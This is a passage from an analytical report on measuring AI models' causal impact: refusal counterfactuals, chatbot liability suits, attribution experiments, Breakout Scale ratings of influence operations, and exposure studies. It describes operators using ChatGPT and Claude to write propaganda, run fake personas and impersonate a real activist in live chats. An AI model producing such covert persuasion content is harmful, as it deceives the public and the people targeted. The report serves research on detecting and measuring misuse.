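With 20 people put off, the probability rises to about 24%. It reaches 54% only when d is 244, which would mean that everyone who received the advice and didn't act would have acted without it. Some people do react against advice, but it is hard to believe that so many would, so under these assumptions the true probability is probably near the lower end.

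The 95% interval for the difference between the groups is 10 to 22 percentage points, which puts the lower bound between about 13% and 29%. A more serious problem than sampling error is that the controls received different advice, so 59.5% is not the share who would have acted unprompted. If that share were 30%, the bounds would be about 60% and 93%. The range from 21% to 54% illustrates the calculation but is not a reliable estimate for any particular piece of advice.

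The same formula can give a lower bound that is much too high when people chose for themselves whether to consult a model. In the earlier example of confounding, 300 of the 1,000 residents who asked a chatbot what was on attended the meeting, as did 100 of the 1,000 who didn't ask. Putting 30% and 10% into the formula gives a lower bound of 67%, but 220 of the askers would have found the meeting without the chatbot. Tian and Pearl also derived bounds that combine trial results with records of what people chose. If a trial showed that 320 of the 2,000 residents would attend with no chatbot available, then the chatbot added 80 to the actual total of 400. Dividing those 80 by the 300 askers who attended gives a lower bound of 27%.

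Civil courts commonly ask whether something is more likely than not, meaning that its probability is above 50%. The lower bound exceeds 50% only if the suggestion more than doubles the rate of the outcome. But judges don't always require a doubling. In *Sienkiewicz v. Greif*, the asbestos case described earlier, the employer lost although the lower bound was only 0.18/1.18, or about 15%.

A group's figure may also be wrong for any one member. At the invented meeting, 80 of the 300 people who attended came because of the message, which is 27%. Suppose 100 of the 300 go to every council meeting. The probability that the message caused a person to attend is zero for those 100 and 40% for the other 200. An evaluator who couldn't tell the two groups apart would report 27% for everyone. More detail about a person, such as a diary entry written before the message arrived, can change the estimate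 again. But matching people more closely to one individual leaves fewer people to compare.

### A campaign that went ahead after a refusal

Usually people see what happened with a model's help and have to guess what would have happened without it. With a campaign against the Japanese politician Sanae Takaichi, who became prime minister in October 2025, they instead saw what happened without a model's help and had to guess what its help would have changed. The campaign was an influence operation, an organised and at least partly covert effort to sway public debate or political decisions.

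According to OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (2026), a ChatGPT user linked to Chinese law enforcement asked in the middle of that month for help with the plan, after Takaichi had criticised human rights conditions in Inner Mongolia. The user already had six elements in mind, including negative comments about her, complaints from fake foreign residents, and accusations of far-right leanings. ChatGPT refused to advise on the plan. About two weeks later, the user asked it to polish a status report on what was clearly the same campaign. The campaign had apparently gone ahead without ChatGPT's help. The status report covered every element except the one about Inner Mongolia.

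Operators have reasons to exaggerate when reporting on their own work, but other evidence supports this report. The status report included a hashtag that OpenAI's investigators found on X, Pixiv and Blogspot from late October, often beside memes on the same themes. The memes did not appear to come from OpenAI's models.

The campaign therefore didn't need ChatGPT's planning help in order to start. It is less clear whether anything replaced that help. Axios' *Chinese law enforcement tried using ChatGPT to discredit Japan's PM, OpenAI says* reports that the operators probably used Chinese AI models running on their own computers. OpenAI is more cautious in its written account. It describes a monthly report in which the user claimed that teams in the province had experimented with models such as DeepSeek-R1 and Qwen2.5, but it could not confirm the claim. A colleague might also have improved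 the plan, or the user might have gone ahead with the original draft. If the user did use the original draft, the help was unnecessary, and the campaign would be little evidence of how easily another tool could have supplied it.

The refusal could also have affected more than whether the operation started. If ChatGPT had helped, it might have produced a better plan, or the same plan sooner and with less staff time. Two weeks passed between the refusal and the status report, but nobody outside the operation knows whether the refusal accounted for any of that time. The Inner Mongolia element is missing, but the operators may have dropped it for reasons unrelated to the refusal.

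The campaign attracted very little attention. By late November, no video that the investigators checked on one of its YouTube channels had more than four views, and the most-viewed meme they found on Pixiv had 108. ChatGPT's refusal may not explain this, because this unit's posts usually did badly. In one update, the user recorded more than 50,000 posts on Western platforms, of which fewer than 150 drew over 300 shares or comments. The user also reported that platforms removed almost 200 of the campaign's accounts in the first few days. Nobody observed the counterfactual, in which ChatGPT refined the plan, so it is unknown whether the campaign would have found an audience with that help.

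OpenAI learned that the campaign had gone ahead because the user returned to the same service to polish a status report. Someone who abandons a plan after a refusal would have no such report, so a collection of cases found this way would overstate how often operations continue after a refusal. Estimating that rate would require following a full set of refused requests, including those from users who never returned, and the company would not see most of what those users did next.

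### When a person's choice breaks the chain

When harm follows a chatbot's answer, a person has usually chosen to act in between. Lawyers often give that choice special weight. In *Causation in the Law*, the legal philosophers H. L. A. Hart and Tony Honoré argued that a free, deliberate and informed act by another person normally breaks the chain of causation between an earlier contribution and the harm. A shop that sells a ladder to a burglar may be a but-for cause of the burglary, but most people would say that the burglar, not the shop, caused it because he chose to commit it.

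The idea applies only to acts that are free and informed. A patient who takes the wrong dose because a chatbot misinformed her has not made an informed choice, so her act doesn't stop the chatbot's error from counting as a cause of the harm. The same may be true when the person is a child or is too ill to decide freely.

The main objection is that another person's deliberate act can be foreseeable. Suppose a decorator leaves a client's front door unlocked and a thief walks in. The thief acted freely and knowingly, but theft is what locking the door should prevent. If the thief's choice always broke the causal chain, the decorator's duty to lock up would mean little. Many courts accept this reasoning and hold a person liable for someone else's deliberate act when that person should have foreseen it and had a duty to guard against it.

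This disagreement arises in a lawsuit over a shooting at Florida State University in April 2025 that killed two people and wounded six. The widow of one of the dead sued OpenAI in federal court in May 2026 over the accused man's conversations with ChatGPT. He has pleaded not guilty, PBS reported. According to Orlando Weekly, the family's lawyers allege that OpenAI was negligent because it built a product that could not or would not push back harder. The complaint, as CyberScoop described it, also alleges that the conversations taken together gave reason to fear that he planned to harm people. The family argues that ChatGPT should have alerted someone that the police might need to investigate. If a court accepted this argument, the shooter's decision would not break the chain of causation, because it is what the missing precautions should have prevented.

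OpenAI has asked the court to dismiss the suit. The company argues that it could not have known what the shooter planned and had no duty to give a warning that could have prevented the shooting, according to Law360's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes*. A company spokesperson told reporters that ChatGPT did not encourage harm and that its answers contained information that "could be found broadly across public sources on the internet" (Fortune, 2026).

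The point about public sources is that ChatGPT was replaceable, with a search engine as the baseline. If that is right, withholding the answers might have changed nothing. But he might not have found the information online or known how to use it, so its availability alone doesn't establish what he would have done. The family's argument about an alert uses a different baseline, in which ChatGPT is present and somebody receives a warning. Whether a search engine could have supplied the same facts is irrelevant to that comparison. The family would need evidence that someone would have received a warning in time and acted on it.

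Foreseeability doesn't measure an effect either, because a company can foresee a harm that its product didn't contribute to, and its product can have effects that nobody could have expected.

The same baseline, a warning to the police, is at issue in suits over a mass shooting in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia, in February 2026. Victims and their families allege that OpenAI was negligent in not reporting the shooter's conversations. Weichel's *OpenAI asks U.S. court to dismiss Tumbler Ridge mass shooting lawsuits* (2026) reports that the company had banned the shooter's account, but the shooter opened another. OpenAI moved to dismiss the suits, arguing that they belong in a Canadian court. The News International's *OpenAI ordered to disclose Tumbler Ridge shooter's ChatGPT records in California lawsuits* (2026) reports that in December a US judge ordered the release of the chat records with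 most redactions removed. Those records can help show what OpenAI could have known, but not what the police would have done with a report.

Another common counterfactual argument is that the person was already at risk. The parents of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old who died by suicide, allege that ChatGPT contributed to his death. According to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not to Blame in Teen's Death by Suicide* (2025), OpenAI responded that the death "was not caused by ChatGPT," pointed to serious risk factors from years before he used it, and said that ChatGPT had directed him to seek help more than 100 times. Earlier risk factors raise p₀, the chance of the outcome without the chatbot, and a higher p₀ lowers both bounds on the probability of necessity if p₁ stays the same, but they don't show that the outcome would have happened without the chatbot in this case.

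In *AI Companies Could Be Liable for Violence Inspired by Their Chatbots*, Ayanian (2026) expects negligence and wrongful death claims of this kind to depend on causation and the facts of each case. California courts ask whether the defendant's conduct was a "substantial factor" in causing the harm. This wording can cover cases where several causes were each sufficient, which the but-for test handles poorly. It also leaves jurors to decide what counts as substantial, so their intuitions about humans and machines could affect the verdict.

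### How people assign causality to a human and an AI

Carro and Lagnado studied such intuitions in five experiments with participants from the UK and the US, who read a short fictional story in which money disappeared after someone hacked into bank accounts. Participants rated on a scale from 0 to 100 how much each party caused the loss and how much blame each deserved. They also rated how likely the loss would have been without each party's contribution, which is a but-for question.

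In one experiment, the AI gave instructions and a human intermediary carried them out. The table compares the results with those from stories in which the roles were reversed.

| Story | Causality rating, human | Causality rating, AI | Loss judged less likely without |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI tells a human to hack accounts | about 84 | about 56 | No detectable difference |
| Human tells an AI to hack accounts | 82 | 62 | No detectable difference |
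| AI asks for money, human chooses to hack | about 92 | about 26 | The human |
| Human asks for money, AI chooses to hack | 51 | 80 | The AI |

When one party specified both the goal and the means, participants rated the human as more of a cause than the AI, whether the human gave or followed the instructions. Yet they saw no clear difference in how much the loss depended on each party, so their causality ratings must have reflected something besides the counterfactual. Carro and Lagnado suggest it was autonomy. A person can refuse an instruction, so following it looks like a choice, whereas an AI that follows an instruction looks more like a tool. When one party specified only the goal, participants attributed most of the causality to whichever party chose the crime, and they also judged that the loss depended more on that party.

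Ratings also depended on how the story described the AI. In two versions, the human made the same request, asking only for money. Participants who read about a single AI system gave the human an average rating of 51, while those who read about a language model that planned the hacking and a software tool that carried it out gave the human an average of 25. Naming the developer as a third party also lowered ratings of the human, but hardly affected ratings of the AI.

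People can hold an adviser responsible for a result even when nobody followed the advice. In *Responsibility for influencing others*, Hu, Gerstenberg and Wu showed 50 people a series of votes in five-member clubs, with no AI involved. Some members had advised others before the vote. Participants rated members on the winning side from 0 to 10 for their responsibility for the result. Advisers averaged 8.29, members who voted independently averaged 7.32, and members who had received advice averaged 7.14. When nobody followed their advice, advisers still averaged 7.86.

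The advisers had also cast votes of their own, so their 7.86 rating reflects those votes as well as their advice. Independent voters are a better comparison, and the gap of about half a point suggests that participants gave some weight to advice that had won no votes. But the gap is uncertain because the 95% interval for the unsuccessful advisers ran from 7.37 to 8.34. Participants rated advisers higher when more people followed them, so apparent influence had some effect on the ratings. But the stories didn't indicate whether the followers would have voted the same way without the advice.

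People may even use different standards for a human and an AI in the same event. In *Towards a computational model of responsibility judgments in sequential human-AI collaboration*, Tsirtsis, Gomez-Rodriguez and Gerstenberg showed 50 participants 16 simulated car journeys in which a human and an AI shared the driving and arrived too late. Some pairs of journeys differed only in the traffic on a route the car never took, which determined whether the car would have arrived on time if the human had made a different decision about who should drive. Participants' ratings of the human's responsibility depended on this counterfactual. Their ratings of the AI fit a simpler model based only on how much the AI had actually contributed to the outcome. A rating of 60 for the human and 40 for the AI would therefore not mean that the human had one and a half times the effect.

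These ratings cannot replace a trial or a careful reconstruction of events, because the participants could not observe what would have happened without the AI. Surveying more people would only give a more precise average of their opinions. The ratings are more useful for predicting how jurors or the public will react to an incident, although people who read a short story online may judge differently from a jury that has heard weeks of evidence.

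## How the impact of influence operations is scored, and what the scores leave out

Investigators who expose an influence operation can usually find its posts, but they can seldom tell whether the posts changed anyone's beliefs or vote. Most readers are anonymous, ballots are secret, and nobody surveyed them before the operation began. Readers also get political news from many other sources, so even a clear shift in opinion could have another cause.

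Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes nine cases in which people used the company's Claude AI models for influence operations. Anthropic sometimes catches operators while they are still planning a campaign, but it can't observe the campaign directly once it goes live. It then has to rely on public reporting, its own web searches and data from other companies.

The operators' own figures are a poor measure of impact. One network that targeted Malaysia kept dashboards of the likes and views its fake accounts had generated, which ran into the millions for one senior government official. But the same software let users choose how many artificial views each target received.

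Investigators score a piece of content by its reach, meaning how many people, communities or platforms it gets to, rather than by its effect on them.

### The six categories of the Breakout Scale

OpenAI and Anthropic both use a scale that Ben Nimmo, an investigator who later joined OpenAI, published in 2020. Brookings' *The Breakout Scale* gives the scale's criteria.

| Category | Criterion |
|---|---|
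| One | Spreads within one community on one platform |
| Two | Spreads in one community across several platforms, or in several communities on one platform |
| Three | Spreads across several social media platforms and reaches several communities |
| Four | Breaks out of social media completely, and mainstream media amplify it |
| Five | High-profile people, such as celebrities or political candidates, amplify it |
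| Six | Triggers a policy response or other concrete action, or includes a call for violence |

Suppose fake residents argue in a town's Facebook group that the council should cut the bus route. If the posts stay there, the operation is in Category One. It reaches Category Two if the posts also catch on in Facebook groups for parents and cyclists, and Category Three if they also spread through several communities on X and TikTok. A story in the regional newspaper would raise it to Category Four, and a mayoral candidate who repeated the claims would raise it to Category Five. If the council then cut the route in response, the operation would be in Category Six.

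Nimmo based the Breakout Scale on evidence that is available as soon as the posts appear and that other researchers can check, so investigators can compare the probable impact of several operations while they are still running. Brookings' *Ben Nimmo on influence operations and the Breakout Scale* (2020) presents it as a way to measure impact that doesn't require measuring changes in the targets' behavior.

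The categories are ranks, so the step from One to Two may not be the same size as the step from Four to Five, and an average of several ratings has no clear meaning. Only Category Six refers to a result outside the media, and even that can be hard to interpret, because the council might have planned to cut the route anyway. A call for violence also counts as Category Six, whether or not anyone acts on it.

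### Three recent ratings

In *PRC-linked influence operations are targeting AI debates in the US* (2026), OpenAI gave its lowest rating, Category One, to a group of ChatGPT accounts it called "Tech and Tariffs". The users, probably in China, had ChatGPT write short comments and draw cartoons attacking US tariffs and technology policy. Apparently fake accounts then posted these on X, where most drew little or no visible engagement. OpenAI chose Category One because it found no spread beyond X. The assessment also covered a connected set of X accounts that falsely claimed ChatGPT users' data had been compromised, though none of them appeared to have posted text from OpenAI's models.

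OpenAI rated the operation promoting the International Burke Institute higher, at the lower end of Category Three. The institute presents itself as a community of experts based in Israel. OpenAI's *Disrupting a new covert influence campaign from Russia* (2026) traced much of its online promotion to ChatGPT users who were very likely in Russia. Their posts appeared on Substack, Telegram, X, Facebook and LinkedIn. Typical posts got few views, but the operation's Telegram channels generally had 10,000 to 20,000 followers each. OpenAI based its rating on the number of platforms and some signs that the operation had reached authentic audiences.

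An operation called "No Bell" rated higher still. A ChatGPT user who was probably in Russia wrote long articles about African geopolitics, and news sites in several African countries published them. Many carried the byline of Dr Manuel Godsin, supposedly a graduate of the University of Bergen. OpenAI found 53 articles under that name but no credible evidence that Godsin existed. One of the operation's Facebook pages had about 3,000 followers and three others had almost none, but OpenAI put the operation at the low end of Category Four because news sites had run its articles. "Trolling Stone", a campaign about a Russian accused of leading a cult in Argentina, got the same rating for the same reason, although its typical Facebook posts drew fewer than ten reactions.

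"No Bell" therefore ranks above the Burke operation, even though a typical Burke Telegram channel had at least three times as many followers as the Facebook page with 3,000. This order may be right, since an article on a news site can look more trustworthy than a post on an unknown channel. The editors who accepted the articles were amplifiers, and they may have had many readers. But OpenAI does not report how many people read the articles, and the scale doesn't distinguish a front-page story from one that almost nobody opened.

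Two scorers could also rate the same operation differently. Anthropic put the Malaysian network in Category Two because its content was on several platforms but showed no sign of reaching authentic communities. It put an automated fake-news operation in Bangladesh in Category Three because matching videos had appeared on several channels and platforms, though it found no evidence that they had reached a wider audience. Under Nimmo's criteria, an operation that is on several platforms but reaches only one community belongs in Category Two, so another scorer could reasonably have put the Bangladesh operation there too.

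A rating can also rest on weak evidence. In October 2024 OpenAI gave a Category Three rating to an operation that ran a brand called Newstop Africa, largely because it appeared to have "information partnerships". When OpenAI (2025) looked at the operation again, the brand's main X account had 172 followers and its most widely shared post had four retweets. Its YouTube videos had about 255,000 views, but OpenAI found no sign that people had shared them elsewhere or that news media had cited them.

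### What ChatGPT contributed to the Burke operation

A Breakout rating covers a whole operation, including the parts in which an AI model had no role. OpenAI's account of the Burke operation has enough detail to identify many of those parts.

| Part of the Burke operation | Origin, according to OpenAI |
|---|---|
| Social media posts promoting the institute's articles | ChatGPT |
| Replies to real Substack users, often asking them to follow the institute | ChatGPT |
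| German posts for a Telegram channel called Lahme Ente ("lame duck") | ChatGPT |
| Logos for a dozen Telegram channels | ChatGPT |
| Articles attributed to experts on the website | Mostly copied: 34 of the 36 that OpenAI checked |
| Reports based on a "sovereignty index" that favoured Russia | Not OpenAI's models |
| Article submissions and conference appearances | Possibly a few real people in Israel, whose link to the operators is unclear |

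Some of the website's articles seem to be machine translations of text written by a Slavic speaker. One called Germany's former "traffic-light" government the "Svetofor coalition", after the Russian word for traffic light. The operators may have used another company's AI for some of this work, since OpenAI can rule out only its own models.

The opening summary of Brandt's *The Influence Operation That Ran on Borrowed Reputations* states that the operation "used ChatGPT to build a credible-looking research institute", complete with papers and an index. According to OpenAI, ChatGPT played a smaller role, producing promotional posts for an institute that the operators had built by other means. Brandt reports that the institute listed at least three current or former experts from the Council on Foreign Relations, none of whom had heard of it. The institute has disputed press coverage of OpenAI's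 findings.

The best evidence that the operation had a real audience was the number of followers on its Telegram channels. For most of those channels, the only ChatGPT output OpenAI describes is a logo and some summaries in Russian for one of the operators. The channels might well have attracted the same followers with a logo from somewhere else, and the operation could have received the same rating.

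The mismatch was greater in "Dark Clark", a Russian operation in Latin America that OpenAI's *Disrupting AI-enabled “false front” operations* described in October 2026. OpenAI rated it Category Five, the first operation it had disrupted at that level, according to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Bans Russian and Iranian ChatGPT Accounts Behind "False Front" Influence Operations* (2026). But the operators used ChatGPT mainly to write internal reports for a superior, though they also used it to make fake leaked documents. *OpenAI says it disrupted Russian and Iranian influence ops that used ChatGPT* (Antoniuk, 2026) adds that the operation's front was a research centre, and that much of what it published seemed to be original work by local employees who did not know they were working for Russians. Treating the Category Five rating as a measure of ChatGPT's influence would therefore credit it with the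 work of many people.

### Operations that do not try to go viral

An operation can also have more influence than its rating suggests. The Breakout Scale gives high ratings to content that spreads widely, but some operators try to win the trust of a small group over a long time.

Anthropic's *Detecting and countering malicious uses of Claude* (2025) describes a business that ran more than 100 fake personas on X and Facebook to promote political views for paying clients in several countries. Claude helped give each persona a consistent political outlook, wrote its replies, and decided whether it should like, share, comment on or ignore a post. The personas engaged with tens of thousands of authentic accounts. None of their content went viral, but the business sought sustained engagement and promoted mostly moderate opinions. Anthropic concluded that investigators needed additional ways to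 assess operations based on "relationship building and community integration".

The figure of tens of thousands doesn't show that the personas built many relationships, because liking a stranger's post once could count as engagement. A case in Anthropic's 2026 report involved much closer contact. People linked to an exiled Iranian opposition group had Claude study about 8,400 Telegram posts by a real activist and then hold live political conversations in his name. As far as Anthropic knows, his contacts did not realise an AI was involved. Anthropic rated the operation Category Two because its content spread through the group's own media and accounts. A message from a trusted friend may influence someone more than thousands of posts from strangers, but nobody measured how much these messages influenced the activist's contacts.

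*Towards A New Toolkit for Measuring AI-Enabled Influence Operations*, presented at the ICML machine learning conference in 2026, proposes a framework for such cases. It argues that the Breakout Scale suits operations that seek virality but works poorly for those that don't need wide exposure. The framework takes into account conversations between individuals and AI, how far an operation has become part of a community, and "information inherent to models". The last presumably means slanted or false material that a model has absorbed and may repeat to anyone who asks.

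These additions would help investigators notice operations that now receive low ratings. But neither being part of a community nor appearing in a newspaper measures an operation's effect, as three invented operations in the town with the bus route show.

| Invented operation | Breakout category | Residents in regular contact with a persona | Votes changed |
|---|---|---|---|
| A newspaper repeats a false story about the buses | Four | 0 | 5 |
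| Personas befriend undecided residents | One | 200 | 30 |
| Personas befriend residents who already want the cut | One | 200 | 0 |

The Breakout Scale ranks the operation that changed five votes above the one that changed 30. A score based on relationships would correct this, but would give the same score to the two groups of personas, even though one changed 30 votes and the other none. To tell the groups apart, an investigator would need to know how the residents would have voted if the personas had never contacted them.

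The abstract of the ICML paper describes no baseline or comparison group that would supply this counterfactual. According to the abstract, the framework can accurately measure impact in case studies where the Breakout Scale falls short, but checking that accuracy would require an independent estimate of the true effect. The paper also aims to assess the uplift that operators get from AI, which would need a baseline too. The framework therefore seems to describe better how influence might occur, but it gets no closer to showing how much occurred.

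An experiment could come closer to measuring an operation's effect on people's views. A platform that discovered a network of personas could remove a random half of them a month before the rest, then survey the people each half had contacted. If those contacted by the remaining personas had moved further towards the operation's views, the difference would estimate the effect of the extra month. But the platform would find it hard to justify knowingly leaving covert accounts in place, particularly before an election.

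Miguel Serrano, Sessa and Lesplingart (2025) tried to improve scoring by revising an index from EU DisinfoLab, a European research organisation, to cover generative AI and coordination across platforms. They also standardised the data and added an automatic calculator, which should help different scorers reach the same result. But agreement between scorers doesn't show that a score tracks changes in belief. CREST, a British research centre on security threats, reports that there is still no agreed framework for measuring the impact of foreign influence.

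### How little research has measured impact

Few researchers have tried to measure effects. *Measuring Changes Caused by Generative Artificial Intelligence* (Lai, Nimmo and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 86 articles and reports from 2019 to 2024 on the harms of generative AI to the information environment. Over a third expressed fears that generative AI would undermine democratic decisions, but only nine claimed to measure impact.

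All nine were one-off laboratory studies on a narrow range of topics. The researchers asked people whether they could tell AI-generated content from human work, asked how much they trusted their ability to do so, or tested whether seeing such content affected their memory. These are fairly distant surrogates for impact, because readers may find an article convincing or disagree with it whether or not they can tell that a machine wrote it.

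The review predates the petition experiments by Hackenburg and colleagues, which measured actions, but only among paid participants. Lai and colleagues argue that laboratory studies need support from data from real settings, where people see many messages repeatedly and bring their own opinions to them.

They also point out that a before-and-after comparison needs a record of operations from before AI was used. Most research on earlier influence operations consists of separate case studies that investigators did not collect systematically. If half of the AI-assisted operations found in a given year stayed in Category One, nobody could tell whether they did better or worse than operations without AI.

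The available data suggest that most of the AI-assisted operations that investigators have exposed reached small audiences. *Cheap Tricks* (Sadek and Fulde-Hardy, 2025), a report from the social media analysis company Graphika, examined nine such campaigns. AI had made them faster and larger, but their content was generally poor, and engagement figures indicated that few of them attracted real audiences.

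Engagement figures can be ambiguous. Shadow Play, a pro-China network of at least 30 YouTube channels, collected 730,000 subscribers and 120 million views across more than 4,500 videos, an average of at most about 27,000 views per video. Yet some videos had no comments, and the comments on others probably came from fake accounts. Automated accounts may have produced many of the views, or real people may have watched without commenting. Different measures can also conflict. Posts from CopyCop, a Russian network of fake news sites, received minimal engagement, but VIGINUM, the French agency that monitors foreign digital interference, judged that the network had achieved very high visibility.

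Sadek and Fulde-Hardy could examine only detected campaigns. Watermarked profile pictures and AI prompts left in published articles make an operation easier to find, so their sample probably overrepresents clumsy operations.

Low reach is nevertheless more informative than high reach. A post seen by only 200 people can directly change at most 200 minds, though those people may then influence others. A post seen by two million people could directly change anywhere from zero to two million. A reliable Category One rating is therefore fairly good evidence of a small effect, unless the operation relied on close relationships. A Category Four or Five rating shows that a large effect was possible, but not that it happened.

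### Linking exposure to surveys

Researchers can estimate an operation's effect more accurately if they know who saw its posts and can survey the same people before and after. Suppose they survey 2,000 residents about cutting the bus route, and half of them later see the fake residents' posts.

| Support for the cut (invented figures) | Before the posts | After the posts | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
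| Saw the posts | 40% | 46% | +6 points |
| Did not see the posts | 30% | 34% | +4 points |

A survey taken only afterwards would show a gap of 12 percentage points, but 10 of those points existed before the posts appeared. Looking only at people who saw the posts would suggest an effect of 6 points, but support also rose by 4 points among everyone else. Subtracting one change from the other gives

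(46 − 40) − (34 − 30) = 2 percentage points.

Statisticians call this method difference-in-differences. It gives the right answer if support in the two groups would have changed by the same amount without the posts. The operators' choice of audience can easily break this assumption. If they aimed the posts at drivers while a rise in fuel tax was turning drivers against public spending, the 2 points could be due to the tax.

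The best-known study of this kind concerns the Internet Research Agency, a Russian company whose staff posed as Americans on social media around the 2016 US presidential election. In *Exposure to the Russian Internet Research Agency foreign influence campaign on Twitter in the 2016 US election* (2023), Eady, Paskhalis and colleagues linked repeated surveys of about 1,500 American Twitter users to data on their feeds. Twitter later identified the agency's accounts, so the researchers could tell whose feeds had contained its posts. They tested whether people with more exposure changed their attitudes more over the campaign or voted differently.

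One percent of users accounted for 70% of exposure, which was concentrated among people who identified strongly as Republicans. Users saw far more from news organisations and politicians than from the agency. Eady and colleagues found no evidence of a meaningful relationship between exposure and changes in attitudes, polarisation or voting.

News outlets had quoted some of the agency's fake accounts as if they belonged to ordinary Americans. That alone puts the operation in at least Category Four under Nimmo's criteria. An operation can therefore receive a high rating even when a study of its audience detects no change in votes.

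The study doesn't rule out an effect. In a sample of 1,500, the most exposed 1% of users are only about 15 people. For a rate near 50%, the 95% margin of error with 15 people is about 25 percentage points in either direction, so the study provides little evidence about whether heavy exposure to the agency's posts changed anyone. Small effects on everyone would be hard to detect too. Donald Trump won the three decisive states of Michigan, Pennsylvania and Wisconsin by about 78,000 votes in total, or roughly 0.6% of the votes cast there, and a survey of this size could not reliably detect a shift that small.

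Strong Republicans were also exposed to the most posts, and most of them were likely to vote for Trump whatever they saw, so the posts could change few of their votes. A post in someone's feed was only a potential exposure, because the user may have scrolled past it. If many users did, having a post in the feed would have a smaller effect than reading it.

The comparison group was also flawed, because people with no exposure on Twitter may have seen the agency's posts on Facebook or Instagram, where it was also active. Others may have read about the fake accounts' opinions in a newspaper. Such spillover hides part of any effect. This is especially a problem for operations in Category Four and above, because their content reaches people through the news even if they never see the original posts.

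A similar study of a recent operation would need people who had agreed to share their feeds and answer surveys before anyone knew the operation existed. Platforms would also have to identify the accounts they removed and keep those accounts' posts so that researchers could match them to the feeds. For the Burke operation, this would mean combining records from at least five platforms. Even complete records of public feeds would miss private conversations like those held in the Iranian activist's name. Researchers could study those only if the people he supposedly wrote to shared their messages, and many people inside Iran would have good reason to refuse.

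## How much of the spread belongs to the model

When investigators know how many people saw a post, they still have to work out how much of that reach was due to the model that wrote it. The account that published the post may already have had thousands of followers, and readers decide whether to pass it on.

### Six tweets from one prompt

Rybar is a Russian network on Telegram and X whose main Telegram channel has about 1.4 million subscribers. In its February 2026 report, OpenAI described ChatGPT accounts linked to Rybar that generated batches of comments, which then appeared on accounts with no declared connection to the network. One prompt produced seven tweets, and OpenAI found six of them on X, each posted by a different account.

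| | Most-viewed tweet | Least-viewed tweet |
|---|---|---|
| Views | over 150,000 | 57 |
| Followers of the account | over 600,000 | 827 |
| Views per 100 followers | about 25 | about 7 |

OpenAI concludes that follower counts probably mattered more to the tweets' success than the fact that an AI wrote them. That is a reasonable explanation of the gap between these two tweets, because texts from one prompt are likely to be of similar quality, and wording alone would hardly make one 2,600 times as popular as another. But follower counts may not explain the whole gap, since the larger account also got three to four times as many views per follower. The wording, the time of posting, X's recommendations or automated views could have contributed to that difference.

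Nobody assigned the tweets to accounts at random. Whoever distributed them may have given the best one to the largest account, and OpenAI could not confirm how they reached the accounts.

A more basic limitation is that ChatGPT wrote all six tweets, so comparing them can't show whether AI-written text spreads better than human-written text. Suppose a human's tweets would have got 75,000 views from the larger account and 28 from the smaller one. The model would then have roughly doubled the views on both accounts, but the ratio between the two accounts' views would be about the same with either writer.

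To measure the model's contribution, someone would have to vary the author and keep the account the same. For example, each account could post tweets by the model and by a human writer in random order. Only the operators could run that experiment. Investigators could instead compare the AI-written posts with other posts by the same accounts, some of which did not come from OpenAI's models. But those posts may be about other subjects, and another company's model may have written them.

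Survey researchers can compare texts without involving accounts. In *How Persuasive Is AI-generated Propaganda?* (2024), Goldstein, Chao and colleagues showed Americans articles written either by foreign propagandists or by GPT-3, an early OpenAI language model. GPT-3's articles were highly persuasive. When a person edited the prompts or picked the best results, the articles were as persuasive as the propagandists' in some conditions. The experiment gave every participant something to read, so it measured how well the text persuades a reader but not how many people would come across it.

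### A propaganda site before and after it adopted AI

DC Weekly was a Russian propaganda site that posed as an American news outlet, with invented journalists. Until September 2023 it copied most of its articles from outlets such as The Gateway Pundit and the Russian broadcaster RT, with few changes. From 20 September it published rewritten versions of other outlets' stories. One of that day's articles still contained a note that GPT-3 had generated it. *Generative propaganda* (Wack, Ehrett and colleagues, 2025) compares the site's output before and after that date.

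Wack and colleagues collected 22,889 articles from April to November 2023. After the switch, the site published 2.4 times as many articles a day as it had earlier in the year. They mostly left the two months before the switch out of this comparison because output had slumped then, which would have exaggerated the increase. Articles also covered a wider mix of topics after the switch.

To find out whether quality had fallen, the researchers randomly chose ten articles about the war in Ukraine from each period and tested them on 880 American adults. Articles from both periods made readers more likely to agree with the article's main claim. The earlier articles were slightly more persuasive, but the difference was not statistically significant. Readers found the site about equally credible in both periods.

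The survey randomised what people read, but the comparison of output was not randomised. Wack and colleagues acknowledge that other things may have changed inside the operation when it adopted AI. The slump just before the switch could indicate a reorganisation. Hamas's attack on Israel, 17 days after the switch, also gave every outlet more to report.

The site also changed its sources, taking many stories from Fox News and Russian state media. Whether this change counts as an effect of AI depends on what the operators would have done without the model. The model could help add the slant they wanted to Fox News stories and translate some of the Russian ones. If the operators switched sources because they had the model, then the model partly caused the extra articles. If they had planned to switch anyway, the before-and-after comparison overstates the model's effect.

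Rewriting may not have saved any time, because copying and pasting an article takes seconds. Some articles accidentally included the model's notes, which show that the operators also used AI to score stories for importance. That may have helped them choose what to publish more quickly.

A similar site that had not adopted AI would have made a useful comparison. If its output had doubled over the same months, the model would account for only a 1.2-fold increase at DC Weekly.

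More articles don't necessarily bring more readers. Wack and colleagues think most of the articles were there to make the site look genuine, as a backdrop for a few invented stories. One of these falsely claimed that Ukraine's president had bought luxury yachts. Tens of thousands of people repeated it on social media, and so did members of the US Congress. The study doesn't estimate how many people would have repeated it if the site had published fewer articles.

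### How sharing multiplies the first contacts

A simple branching model shows how strongly the final audience depends on people's willingness to pass something on. Let R be the average number of new people each person brings in. One initial contact brings in R people, they bring in R × R more, and so on. If S is the total, including the first person, then everyone after the first person belongs to one of R smaller copies of the same process. So S = 1 + R × S, which gives

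S = 1 + R + R² + R³ + … = 1 / (1 − R).

This holds only if R is below 1. At 1 or above, the numbers don't shrink from one round to the next, and on average the spread continues until it runs out of new people.

Suppose a model persuades 100 residents to attend the town meeting about the bus route, and everyone who decides to come asks ten neighbours. R is 0.5 if 5% of those neighbours agree and 0.8 if 8% agree.

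| People brought in (invented figures) | R = 0.5 | R = 0.8 |
|---|---|---|
| By the model | 100 | 100 |
| By those 100 people | 50 | 80 |
| In the round after that | 25 | 64 |
| In all later rounds | 25 | 256 |
| Total | 200 | 500 |

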